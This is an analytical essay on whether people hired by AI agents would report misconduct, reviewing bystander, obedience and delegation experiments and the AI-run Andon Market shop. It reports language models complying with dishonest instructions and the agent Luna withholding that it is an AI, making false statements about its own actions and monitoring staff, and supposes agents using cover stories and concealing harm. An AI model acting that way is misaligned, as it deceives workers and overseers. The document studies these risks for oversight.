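The first result looks bad for human oversight because adding a witness cut the chance of a report by more than a third. The volunteer's dilemma predicts this drop if, for willing insiders, the burden of reporting is about 80% as large as the benefit. These insiders cared about the outsiders, but only weakly, and having somebody else who could help was enough to stop most of them from acting.

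The second result suggests that a reward might be especially useful when an agent hires many workers, because people who gain from making a report themselves have less reason to leave it to others. A worker who wants to reach the police before being caught also has a selfish motive, and the presence of many other suspects would not weaken that motive and might strengthen it.

*The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examines why managers often don't know about problems that everybody below them knows about. It concludes that employees feel less need to raise an issue when they think their colleagues could raise it too. According to Maryland Smith (2019), the University of Maryland's business school, the researchers surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company and ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. In all three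 studies, people were less willing to speak up about open secrets, even after the researchers controlled for whether speaking up seemed safe and whether it seemed likely to make a difference.

Fear and futility are the usual explanations for silence at work, but neither seems to account for the effect. However, the company study is correlational, and the working adults responded to an imagined scenario. The research also covers ordinary ideas and concerns, most of which involve no wrongdoing. An employee might leave it to a colleague to mention a faulty printer but still report a theft.

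Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's coworkers had good relationships with their managers, and their studies supported this. It makes sense to leave a complaint to a coworker the boss listens to. People hired by an AI agent for errands seldom have such a coworker, so this reason for silence should be weaker among them. But they could leave the complaint to the hiring site instead if they believed it was checking every job.

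### Witnesses who cannot see one another

Seeing the other witnesses can make a person more or less likely to stay silent. The essay *Bystander Apathy* recounts another experiment, in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. When people were alone, 75% left to report it. When three people who knew nothing about the experiment were together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of groups. When one person sat with two of the researchers' helpers, who ignored the smoke, that person reported it 10% of the time.

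If three people had each reported the smoke independently at the 75% rate of people who were alone, somebody would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. This is a much worse result than any in the seizure experiment, where having more witnesses roughly made up for each one being less likely to report. Smoke is ambiguous, so people look at those around them to judge whether it is serious. Each of them is also trying to look calm, so they end up reassuring one another, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

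People in separate rooms cannot reassure one another in this way. Philpot and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Stalder's 2008 reanalysis of older experiments, in which larger groups were more likely to help when witnesses were apart but knew about each other.

An AI agent that hires people separately would therefore lose one reason for witnesses to stay silent. Workers who don't know about each other can't leave the reporting to someone else. Each should behave like a lone witness, so the formula for independent witnesses should work fairly well, as long as the workers have noticed something wrong.

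An agent could change this with a single message, for example by telling each worker that a safety team and nine other contractors had already looked at the job. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues found that the bystander effect was weaker when witnesses were not strangers. It was also weaker when the other witnesses were real participants who could react than when they were helpers told to do nothing or were present only virtually. Workers who know each other only as names in a group chat are strangers and only virtually present, so the effect seems likely to be stronger among them.

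Isolated people also cannot encourage each other to object, as the students in Palermo did, or share what they have noticed. One courier may find a delivery address odd and another may find a parcel's contents odd, but neither has enough to report.

### Correlated silence

The formula for at least one report fails most badly when the same thing keeps everybody quiet. Imagine that an agent tells all its workers that they are helping with a film shoot. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the story is good enough to fool all of them, in which case nobody reports. Otherwise they all see through it, and each independently reports with a probability of 30%. The chance of at least one report is then:

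0.4 × (1 − 0.7^N)

Any given worker has a 12% chance of reporting (0.4 × 0.3). The table compares these workers with others who also have a 12% chance each but whose decisions have nothing to do with one another:

| Workers | At least one report, if independent | At least one report, if they all hear the same story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 33% |
| 20 | 92% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 40% |

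The reporting rate is the same in both columns, so surveying individual workers could not distinguish the two situations. But with a shared story, the chance that anyone reports never rises above 40%, however many people the agent hires.

Besides believing the same cover story, witnesses may all need the money, not know whom to tell, or expect the police to ignore them. Workers who each see one fragment of a plan may all stay silent because no fragment looks wrong. These shared reasons can silence people who have never heard of one another, whereas the bystander effect makes each person less likely to report because of the other witnesses.

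Real organisations show some signs of correlated silence. Reporting rates varied widely between federal agencies under the same law, which suggests that colleagues share some of their reasons for speaking or keeping quiet. Correlation could also help explain why employees exposed so few of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Perhaps every employee had a small, independent chance of speaking out, or perhaps people were quite willing to speak in a few companies and nobody was in the rest. If the second explanation is closer to the truth, more witnesses of the same kind would have exposed few additional frauds.

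Correlation would matter less if the witnesses had different information and different reasons to stay silent. Fifty couriers who have heard the same story about a film shoot may all believe it, but a bookkeeper who sees that the production has no actors, no cameras and a large bill for fertiliser is more likely to realise that it is false.

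## Experiments on unethical orders from AI supervisors

The students in Amsterdam got their unethical request from a man in the same room, whereas someone recruited by an AI agent would get it from software. Several groups of researchers have tested whether this makes people less obedient, and found that it often does, by a modest amount. But these experiments are only indirect evidence about reporting, because they measure whether people follow an order or speak to the supervisor who gave it, not whether they tell anyone else.

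### Four experiments with human and AI bosses

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. They consistently found that people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

The difference appeared again in the fourth experiment, in which participants had money at stake in their choices. This makes the finding more credible, because people predict their own obedience poorly, as the Amsterdam students did. Someone with only a hypothetical AI boss may find it easy to imagine defying it.

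Lanz and colleagues argue that people are less likely to obey unethical orders from an AI supervisor because they see less of a mind in it than in a human. Psychologists usually divide perceived mind into agency, such as the ability to think, plan and communicate, and experience, such as the ability to feel pain, pleasure or fear. In the first experiment, perceived mind helped to account for the lower obedience to the AI. This correlation can't show that perceived mind is the cause, so the next two experiments varied it directly. One compared two AI supervisors, and the other compared two human supervisors.

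It makes sense that people would be less likely to obey a boss with less of a mind. A human boss can take the blame for an order, may have good reasons that they haven't explained, and may be hurt or angry if an employee refuses. People probably expect less of this from software.

The difference between human and AI supervisors also depended on employees' characteristics, including their age and general tendency to comply without dissent. An AI agent that hires online could exploit this variation by rehiring the people who did as it asked.

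### People also follow good advice less when it comes from an AI

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people are less willing to do good for an AI supervisor than for a human one. This suggests that people who resist unethical orders from an AI are not only resisting wrongdoing. In six experiments, about 1,500 people recruited through a Chinese survey platform imagined working for a company that was collecting money or time for a good cause. They said how much they would give, read a recommendation from either a human supervisor, such as "Manager Wang", or an AI one, such as "Algorithm CSD300", and then gave a final answer.

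Xu and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the recommendation:

compliance = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

Someone who first offered 100 hours of volunteering, read a recommendation of 416 and then offered 258 would score 0.5. These are the average scores in five of the experiments:

| What the supervisor recommended | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
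| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walking 98,000 steps in a week for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000 yuan bonus to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Giving 5,600 yuan of the bonus towards a colleague's child's heart surgery | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year of volunteering at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The individual results are shaky. The first was barely significant, and it lost significance when Xu and colleagues controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The formula also produces extreme scores for people whose first answer is close to the recommendation. Someone who moved from 5,500 yuan to 6,000 would score 5, which may be why one of the averages is above 1. But all five differences are in the same direction. The first four were about a third of a standard deviation, so a random person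 with a human supervisor would score higher than a random person with an AI supervisor about 60% of the time.

Xu and colleagues think that people worry less about being judged by an AI than by a human. They tested this in the remaining experiment, which involved a donation for earthquake relief. Some participants read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and others read that the donation would not count. People complied more with the human (0.72) than with the AI (0.50) when the donation counted, but there was no significant difference when it didn't. Whether the donation counted also mattered more than who the supervisor was, since average compliance was 0.61 when it counted and 0.26 when it didn't.

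Worry about being judged is probably only part of the explanation. It accounted for about 11% of the difference between the human and the AI in the experiment about the team member in hardship, and about 40% in the one about the child's surgery. Xu and colleagues describe the second result as full mediation because the remaining 60% was not statistically significant, but a lack of significance doesn't show that the remainder is zero.

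The researchers also tested perceived mind as an alternative explanation. Participants rated the AI much lower than the human on capacity for feeling (3.1 against 5.8) and slightly lower on agency (5.4 against 6.0). Overall perceived mind came close to significantly explaining the difference in compliance but did not, while the perceived ability to communicate explained part of it. The two explanations may be compatible, since only something with a mind can think badly of anyone.

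### Do people resist wrongdoing, or just AI?

There are at least three ways to interpret these results. People may be quicker to resist wrongdoing when an AI orders it. They may obey AI less whatever it asks for. Or they may object to AI only when it gets involved in moral questions, which would explain why they resist both its unethical orders and its appeals for charity. Experiments with other kinds of orders help to choose between these interpretations, though many of them used robots:

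| Study | What the authority wanted | Obeyed a human | Obeyed an AI or robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Electric shocks for a stranger | 90% | 90% |
| Maj and colleagues | Hours of dull computer work | 75% | 63% |
| Suri and colleagues | Waiting, at a cost, for a signal | 63.9% | 64.3% |

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, had people change the extensions of computer files while either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them. Whenever someone stopped for more than ten seconds, the supervisor encouraged them to go on. According to SWPS University, the Polish university that hosted the experiment, people supervised by the robot were less obedient and changed 37% fewer files. Nobody has a moral reason to refuse to rename files, so this looks like lower compliance in general.

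*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a harmless practice task. People complied more with a human coach than with any of the robot coaches. Even so, most people with a robot coach kept practising at its request after saying they wanted to stop.

A gap in obedience like the one Maj and colleagues found would hardly slow an agent that hires people online. If 63% of candidates obeyed instead of 75%, the agent would have to ask an average of 1.6 people instead of 1.3 to find one who obeyed.

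*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a version of Milgram's electric shock experiment. Either a professor or a robot told people to shock someone in the next room, who in reality received no shocks. Each group had 20 people, and two in each withdrew, according to the news service Science in Poland. The other 90% continued to the end, but the procedure stopped at the tenth button, labelled 150 volts, so this figure is not comparable with the 65% who went all the way in Milgram's study. With groups this small, the true difference in obedience to the professor and the robot could be nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, so the result doesn't contradict Lanz and colleagues. It does show that people will sometimes follow a machine's orders to hurt somebody.

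The largest of the three studies, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), found that almost exactly the same share of people obeyed a rule whether ChatGPT or a person had chosen it. The 977 American participants each saw a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a button to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds and so cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half of the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another user of the same research site had. The data make a difference of more than about 7 percentage points between the groups unlikely.

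Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to the other user (3.9 versus 5.7 on an 11-point scale), so a lack of closeness does not seem to be enough to make people disobey.

This result seems to favour the moral interpretation, since the gap disappeared when the rule had no moral content. But the gap also disappeared in Xu and colleagues' earthquake experiment, where the request was moral and the supervisor would not evaluate the donation. In both experiments, the human had no way to reward or punish anyone for the choice. Perhaps people obey a human boss more than an AI mainly because they care what the boss thinks of them, and they don't have that reason to obey a stranger on a website.

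If that is right, comparing the agent with a human boss is misleading for recruited humans. Without the agent, most of them would work for another stranger with an account name, whom they might obey no more than they obey the agent. An agent that can rate its workers is also more like the supervisor who evaluates everything than the powerless rule-setter in the coin experiment.

None of this rules out some additional resistance to wrongdoing. A good test would have both a human and an AI give harmless and unethical orders in the same experiment, and check whether the gap between obedience to the human and to the AI is larger for the unethical orders. Comparing separate studies is a poor substitute, because a robot in a laboratory differs from an algorithm in a written scenario in many ways besides the orders given.

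### More capable and persuasive AI

Lanz and colleagues' paper went online in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, so their participants had little experience of AI that could hold a conversation. Most of the AI supervisors in Xu and colleagues' scenarios were just as limited. They had names that looked like product codes and sent only one email.

Xu and colleagues found that small changes in how an AI supervisor was presented could increase compliance. In the experiment about the children's home, some participants read about "Algorithm CyBer", described in the third person, and others about "Archie", which introduced itself with "Hi! I'm Archie". Average compliance was 0.42 with CyBer, 0.62 with Archie and 0.72 with a human manager, so the name and greeting closed two-thirds of the gap between CyBer and the human. AI agents today write in the first person by default,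 and some of the people they hire never learn that the employer is software.

Even a weak model can encourage people to cheat. The Decoder, a technology news site, described an experiment called *The Corruptive Force of AI*, in which participants could profit by lying about the roll of a die. Advice written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, led people to behave unethically, even when they knew an AI had written it. Advice isn't an order, and these participants may have welcomed an excuse to lie for money, but a person recruited by an AI agent would also be paid for going along.

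No one appears to have run a replication in which a current conversational AI gives the unethical orders. Suri and colleagues used ChatGPT's name but did not let it talk to anyone, so they could not test whether it would have persuaded more people to obey. A current model could answer a worker's doubts, invent a harmless purpose for the job, or mention that other workers had already agreed.

An AI agent might get more workers to comply by telling them that most others do. Suri and colleagues also asked people whether they would follow a rule if they knew how many others followed it, and paid them according to their answers. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 44% said they would follow it if at most a fifth of other people did, and 66% said they would if more than four-fifths did. Workers who never meet can't easily check what an agent tells them about the others.

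So the gap that Lanz and colleagues found has probably shrunk. If people disobey an AI because it seems to have little mind, they should obey it more as it gets better at conversation. But wide publicity about AI agents misbehaving could make people more suspicious of the agents' orders, and none of these experiments tested that.

### Speaking up to an algorithm

People who are less afraid of an AI supervisor's opinion of them might also find the supervisor easier to criticise. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, using three experiments with written scenarios. They studied "voice", meaning offering suggestions or raising concerns to improve how the organisation works. Participants were more willing to speak up to an algorithm than to a human leader. They thought the algorithm would be fairer, which made them feel safer about speaking.

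Wang and colleagues argue that a human leader may take a suggestion as a challenge to their authority, or see the employee as a troublemaker. People expect an algorithm to consider only the content of the suggestion. This fits Xu and colleagues' findings, since people who worry less about being judged could be both less obedient and more outspoken.

However, the preference for the algorithm disappeared when the tasks were emotional rather than analytical, perhaps because people doubted that an algorithm could deal with emotional tasks. People might happily tell an AI that a delivery route is inefficient, but telling it that a job is going to get someone hurt may be closer to the emotional kind of task.

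Raising a concern with an AI agent could help if the agent has made an honest mistake, because it may correct the plan or ask its user. If the agent is pursuing the harm deliberately, the complaint only warns it, and it may conceal what it has done, as the agent in the AI Security Institute's exercise did. A worker who receives a polite, reassuring answer may also feel that they have done their part and never contact the police. Workers who believe that algorithms are fair would be more likely to respond this way.

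### What disobedient workers do next

Less obedience is only as useful as whatever people do instead. Suppose that an AI had made the request in Amsterdam and that compliance fell by the same proportion as in Maj and colleagues' experiment, from 77% to about 65%. The table shows the chance that a report comes first if an agent approaches people one at a time until somebody accepts or reports:

| Who gives the order, and how people react | Comply | Refuse quietly | Report | Report comes first |
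|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human, as in Amsterdam | 77% | 14% | 9% | 10% |
| An AI; the extra refusers keep quiet | 65% | 26% | 9% | 12% |
| An AI; the extra refusers all report | 65% | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| An AI; the extra refusers keep quiet, and half of those who would have reported also just leave | 65% | 30.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

Obedience is the same in the last three rows, but the chance that a report comes first ranges from 6% to 24%. An experiment that recorded only obedience would give the same result for all three.

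There are good reasons to expect fewer reports. If an AI employer seems mindless, a strange order from it may look like a malfunction, and people who get nonsense from a machine tend to end the session rather than report it. People may also be less angry about the same wrong. Xu and colleagues cite 2023 research by Bigman and others, which found that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. Finally, worry about being judged can make people behave well, and it led Xu and colleagues' participants to give more to charity. But someone who works alone for an AI has no colleague or manager who would think less of them for staying silent.

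But workers may be more likely to report an AI for other reasons. A worker who feels no loyalty to an AI has no reason to protect it, and need not worry about getting a decent boss fired. Following orders also sounds like a weaker excuse when the orders came from software, so workers may feel more responsible for what they do. If they expect an algorithm not to hold a grudge, as Wang and colleagues' participants perhaps did, they should be less afraid to report it.

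The first set of reasons seems stronger for minor or ambiguous wrongdoing, where a worker can easily dismiss an odd request as a glitch. When a worker realises that someone could die, a lack of outrage at the software probably matters much less, so the absence of loyalty and fear may matter more.

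## An experiment on reporting misconduct delegated to AI

The experiments with AI supervisors did not let people report an unethical order to anyone else. One later experiment gave people that option, but in it a person gave the order and an AI carried it out. The experiment built on earlier research on whether people ask machines to cheat for them and whether the machines comply.

### Asking a machine to cheat

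*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says in a press release with the same title that more than 8,000 people took part.

Most of the experiments used a die-roll task. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. In the first two studies, some people reported the rolls themselves, while others left the reporting to a simple computer program and told it what to do in one of three ways:

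| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 1, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without specifying them. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview the institute published, the researchers compare using the dial to telling someone to minimise your tax bill and then looking the other way.

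In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues gave the same kind of dial to 788 people and showed some of them exactly what the program would report at each setting. This made no significant difference, so people did not cheat just because they were unsure what the dial would do. When the ends of the dial were labelled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share of people who chose the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%.

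These results compare cheating through a machine with cheating in person, so they don't show that people ask a machine to cheat more than they would ask another human to. To test that, Köbis and colleagues had participants write instructions in their own words for both a person and a chatbot. In the die-roll task, the amount of cheating participants wanted did not differ significantly between the two. In a second task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 83% of what they had earned and the person to declare 85%.

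There was a much larger difference in what the person or the chatbot then did. These are the shares that complied with fully dishonest instructions, according to the Max Planck Institute:

| Task | People who complied | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other language models also complied with most of these instructions. All four models are old, and current ones might behave differently. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

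The people who received the instructions resemble recruited humans in some ways, since they were doing small paid tasks for a stranger they never met. More than half of them refused to cheat fully, whereas 77% of the Amsterdam students complied with a man in the same room. Refusing was cheap, though. They could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the instruction's writer wanted, and only one of the four sets of instructions they handled counted towards this bonus. Honest reporting would match a demand for ten sixes on only two of the ten rolls, so the expected loss was about 10 cents:

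8 × 5 cents × 1/4 = 10 cents

These refusals would also do little to stop a determined cheat, who would need to ask only 2.4 people on average to find a willing one. The people who refused had no way to report the request, so the experiments can't show how many would have reported it.

### Giving observers a way to report

*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) added people who could report misconduct. The experiment began with 600 principals, people who give instructions for another person or an AI to carry out. Each principal told either a human or an AI how strongly to prioritise profit over accuracy when reporting die rolls. Inflated reports could now cost a charity money.

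In the earlier studies, only people instructing a machine used a dial of this kind. Purcell and colleagues had principals make the same choice for a human and for an AI, which makes the comparison fairer. They found that delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to a human, both because principals asked for worse behaviour and because the AI was more likely to comply.

Next, 300 observers could pay some of their own money to flag a principal's instruction. If they did, the principal's gain went to the charity instead. The more unethical an instruction was, the more likely observers were to flag it. They were not significantly more or less likely to flag an instruction sent to an AI than an equally unethical one sent to a human.

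Observers nevertheless flagged more instructions under AI delegation, because more of those instructions were seriously unethical. Purcell and colleagues calculate that the extra flags, combined with what the humans and AIs did, fully offset the harm from delegating to AI. This probably means the flags removed only the extra harm compared with human delegation, so the charity may still have lost something.

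*Hiding Behind Machines* concluded that artificial agents may help people evade punishment, which gave reason to expect a different result. The results may differ because the observers here were judging an instruction, and an order to cheat a charity is equally dishonest whether a person or an AI receives it. People may be more lenient when they see only a bad outcome and can't tell whether to blame the user or the machine.

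The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two flagging rates were the same. If each of the 300 observers had made one decision, and half had judged instructions to an AI, a gap of up to about 11 percentage points could have been due to chance. Several decisions per observer would give a more precise comparison.

### How equal flagging can offset greater harm

Observers could cancel out the extra harm from AI delegation without being any stricter about AI, but only if their flagging rate rose steeply with the seriousness of the request. If they flagged 40% of all dishonest instructions, however bad, the charity would lose 40% less under both kinds of delegation, and AI delegation would still be worse by the same proportion.

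An example with invented flagging rates shows how this works. On the dial that Engelmann and colleagues used, the middle setting produced reports adding up to 48, which is 13 more than the honest total. The most dishonest setting produced 60, which is 25 more. Suppose that each extra point takes one cent from a charity, and that observers flag 20% of middle requests and 60% of extreme ones. If a flag restores all the money, the charity's average loss per request is:

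- Middle request: 13 × 0.8 = 10.4 cents
- Extreme request: 25 × 0.4 = 10 cents

A principal who moves from the middle to the extreme asks for almost twice as much harm but causes slightly less of it on average. Now suppose that 100 principals instruct humans, another 100 instruct an AI, and everyone gets what they ask for:

| | Human delegation | AI delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 40 | 40 |
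| Middle requests | 40 | 10 |
| Extreme requests | 20 | 50 |
| Charity's loss without flagging | $10.20 | $13.80 |
| Number of requests flagged | 20 | 32 |
| Charity's loss with flagging | $6.16 | $6.04 |

The observers treat humans and AI the same, but they flag 60% more requests when people delegate to AI. The extra harm from AI delegation disappears, and the charity still loses about $6 whether the delegate is a human or an AI.

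Flagging could easily fail to offset the harm fully if compliance or flagging rates changed. If humans carried out only 42% of the extreme requests and the AI carried out 93%, as in the earlier die-roll study, the charity would lose $5.00 under human delegation and $5.69 under AI delegation, even with flagging. Observers would have to flag about 67% of extreme requests, instead of 60%, to close the gap. If everyone complied but flagging became more expensive and observers flagged only half as often, the charity would lose $8.18 under human delegation and $9.92 under AI delegation. So the finding that flagging fully offset the harm depends on the experiment's payoffs, and is less likely to carry over to other situations than the finding that observers treated the two kinds of delegation alike.

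### Who the wrongdoer is

In Purcell and colleagues' experiment, the wrongdoer was always a human. The AI followed that person's instructions, and a flag cost the person money. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people would report an AI that misbehaves on its own initiative.

The results apply best to cases where a criminal deliberately uses an AI agent to recruit helpers. Workers who know that there is a person behind the agent, and what that person asked for, may be about as willing to report the plan as if the criminal had hired them directly.

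The experiment's results apply less well to cases like Krook's pyramid scheme, in which the user asked only for lots of money and the agent devised the crime. A worker who discovered the scheme might think nobody was to blame and not report it, or might find it easier to report because doing so would help an innocent user instead of costing somebody money. The experiment gives no reason to favour either guess.

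### What the observers could see

The observers judged the principal's instruction itself, whereas someone hired by an AI agent usually sees only a job description. Even a person who can read the instruction may not recognise its intent. Scientific American quotes some of the instructions from the earlier experiments. One participant in the tax task wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, in the die-roll task, told the AI to do what it thought was right but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An observer could easily flag the first, but the second is only a hint, and its writer could deny asking for anything dishonest.

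In the tax task, principals wanted slightly more cheating from the chatbot than from a person, but independent readers noticed no difference between the two sets of instructions. If observers had been flagging these instructions, the extra dishonesty might have gone unpunished. Purcell and colleagues avoided this problem by having principals say how much they wanted to prioritise profit, but real users who want deniability will probably be vaguer.

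An agent that hires people can also describe the work in words that suit its purpose. Engelmann and colleagues' participants were more willing to cheat when the dial was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "cheating", although the effect on their earnings was the same. These participants were giving instructions rather than receiving them, but workers might similarly find it easier to accept a job called "adjusting records" than one called "falsifying records".

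Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A log of everything a user told an agent, and everything the agent told its workers, would be very useful to an investigator, but the user and the company running the agent are more likely to have it than a courier is. A moderator at a hiring site who could read every job one account had posted would be in a better position than the courier, and would resemble the observers more closely than any of the workers do.

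### Whether they work for the wrongdoer

The observers were outsiders who had no part in the cheating. They were not whistleblowers under Near and Miceli's definition, unlike nearly everyone in Beri and Baker's sample. An outsider doesn't have to act against an employer, give up pay for the job or admit to helping.

A recruited human is more like the people who received the dishonest instructions than like the observers. A more relevant version of the experiment would let those people carry out the instruction, quietly refuse, or refuse and report it. Researchers could then see whether those who refused also reported it.

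Such an experiment could also test whether people are less likely to report misconduct once they have started to comply. A worker might first receive a harmless instruction, then one that cost the charity a little, and finally one that cost it a lot. The observers in Purcell and colleagues' experiment did not have to help with a milder request before judging a bad one.

### An easy way to report

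The observers had a ready way to report, so they didn't have to think of reporting, find the right office or persuade an official to believe them. A flag was also certain to take away the principal's gain, so the sense of futility that kept many federal employees silent hardly applies here. Someone who reports an AI agent to the police or a hiring site can't be sure that the report will have any effect.

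A ready way to report is probably the experiment's easiest condition to reproduce. A hiring site could put a report button next to every job and hold payment for a reported job until a moderator had reviewed it. Workers would still have to recognise that something was wrong, but they would not have to work out whom to tell. Some would also report harmless jobs, either by mistake or to avoid doing work they had accepted, so moderators would need a quick way to identify these reports.

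### A fixed price for reporting

An observer in the experiment knew exactly what a flag would cost and could decide whether helping the charity was worth it. Employees seldom know in advance whether they will suffer retaliation for reporting or how bad it will be.

A person on a one-off job can predict the consequences of reporting better than an employee can, but less well than an observer. Much of what they would lose may be a fee whose exact amount they know, so their decision resembles an observer's more than an employee's does. Other consequences, such as a bad review or hours of police questioning, are harder to predict.

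Purcell and colleagues see their results as supporting institutional protections for whistleblowers. Good protection would limit how much a person could lose by reporting, which would make real reporting more like the experiment. For people recruited by AI agents, a hiring site could provide part of this protection by paying the lost fee to anyone who reports a job in good faith and by hiding the worker's name from the account that hired them.

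## A San Francisco shop where an AI agent manages human staff

The staff of Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, have worked for an AI since April 2026, whereas laboratory participants deal with one for a few minutes. An agent called Luna manages the shop for its owner, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI agents run businesses.

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It manages the shop through email, a phone line and security cameras.

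Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post that Luna wrote 13 days after the opening, adds a bank account, the messaging service Slack and the staff schedule to the list. It says that Luna approves orders and shift changes without asking anyone, and turns to "the Board" (apparently people at Andon Labs) when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that an SFGate reporter who visited in September thought humans still had to "rubber stamp" every decision. Luna's actual independence is probably somewhere between these two accounts, since it seems to handle routine matters alone but could not dismiss anyone without human approval.

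### What Luna told job candidates

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It hired two people at first and a third by August.

Accounts differ slightly on whether candidates knew they were talking to an AI. According to The Next Web, Luna did not always tell them unless they asked directly. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna withheld this when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring. Luna said the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants", but it was referring to the job listing.

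These accounts are consistent if the listing didn't mention that Luna was an AI, Luna volunteered it in some calls but not others, and candidates who asked got a true answer. Luna doesn't deny being an AI in either account. An earlier agent that Andon Labs and Anthropic put in charge of a lunchroom shop did worse by claiming to be a human in a blue blazer. Anyone who took a job at Andon Market would soon have found out that an AI ran it, because the store has a welcome sign that reads "First AI run store!!!", according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

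Luna left out an awkward fact because that made hiring easier, even though it had no crime to hide and its owner was going to publicise the experiment. An agent with wrongdoing to hide would have a much stronger reason to leave things out.

### Luna's mistakes and who noticed them

Many of Luna's mistakes were harmless. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor, and it tried to hire a painter who lived in Afghanistan.

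Others were more serious. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists surveillance of the workers and false statements by Luna about its own actions. The database classifies press reports, and the OECD warns that the contents are not its official views. Many shops have cameras, so how serious the surveillance was depends on what Luna did with the footage. SFist, a local news site, also ran a headline in April saying that Luna was paying female employees less. With so few staff, a single negotiation could have produced such a gap, but unequal pay can be illegal, and an employee who discovered it could have reported it to a regulator.

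| What Luna did | Who made it known | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Left the fact that it was an AI out of job listings | Andon Labs | The company published it |
| Made false statements and monitored staff | Journalists, including NBC News | The OECD's database listed it as an incident |
| Lost the staff schedule the day after opening | Luna | It emailed every employee to ask someone to come in |
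| Forgot its own rules on lateness | Andon Labs | The company told it to search its memory |
| Kept mistaking an electrical cover for a stray coaster | *IEEE Spectrum*, after interviewing a clerk | Luna had repeatedly asked him to remove it |
| Went offline when nobody else could take payment | Two customers | They exchanged emails for two weeks and received broken mugs |

None of these accounts describes an employee reporting Luna to Andon Labs or to an authority, but a private complaint to the company would not have made the news. Andon Labs also has logs of Luna's conversations, so telling Luna about a problem may have amounted to telling the company.

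The staff may also have seen little that seemed worth reporting. Most of what they are known to have seen was incompetence, and they could reasonably assume that a company studying Luna's failures already knew about it. Hussain and colleagues found that people leave it to others to raise problems that are widely known, so Andon Labs' close attention may make its employees less likely to report, though it also makes their reports less necessary.

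### What the staff say about their manager

Employees have had plenty of chances to complain to a journalist. Pirate Wires (2026) interviewed one a few days after the dismissal was reported. He called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and Luna "a damn near non-entity". He was not unsettled by the dismissal and was more concerned that Luna was failing to make money. Felix, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist, but he considered Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when people needed time off. In December, KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) also included interviews with the staff about the fallout from the dismissal.

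Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* is much more negative. It says employees called working for an algorithm "nauseating" and "disgusting", but it doesn't name them or say who interviewed them. The first-hand interviews deserve more weight, although people may be polite when they talk to reporters about their current workplace.

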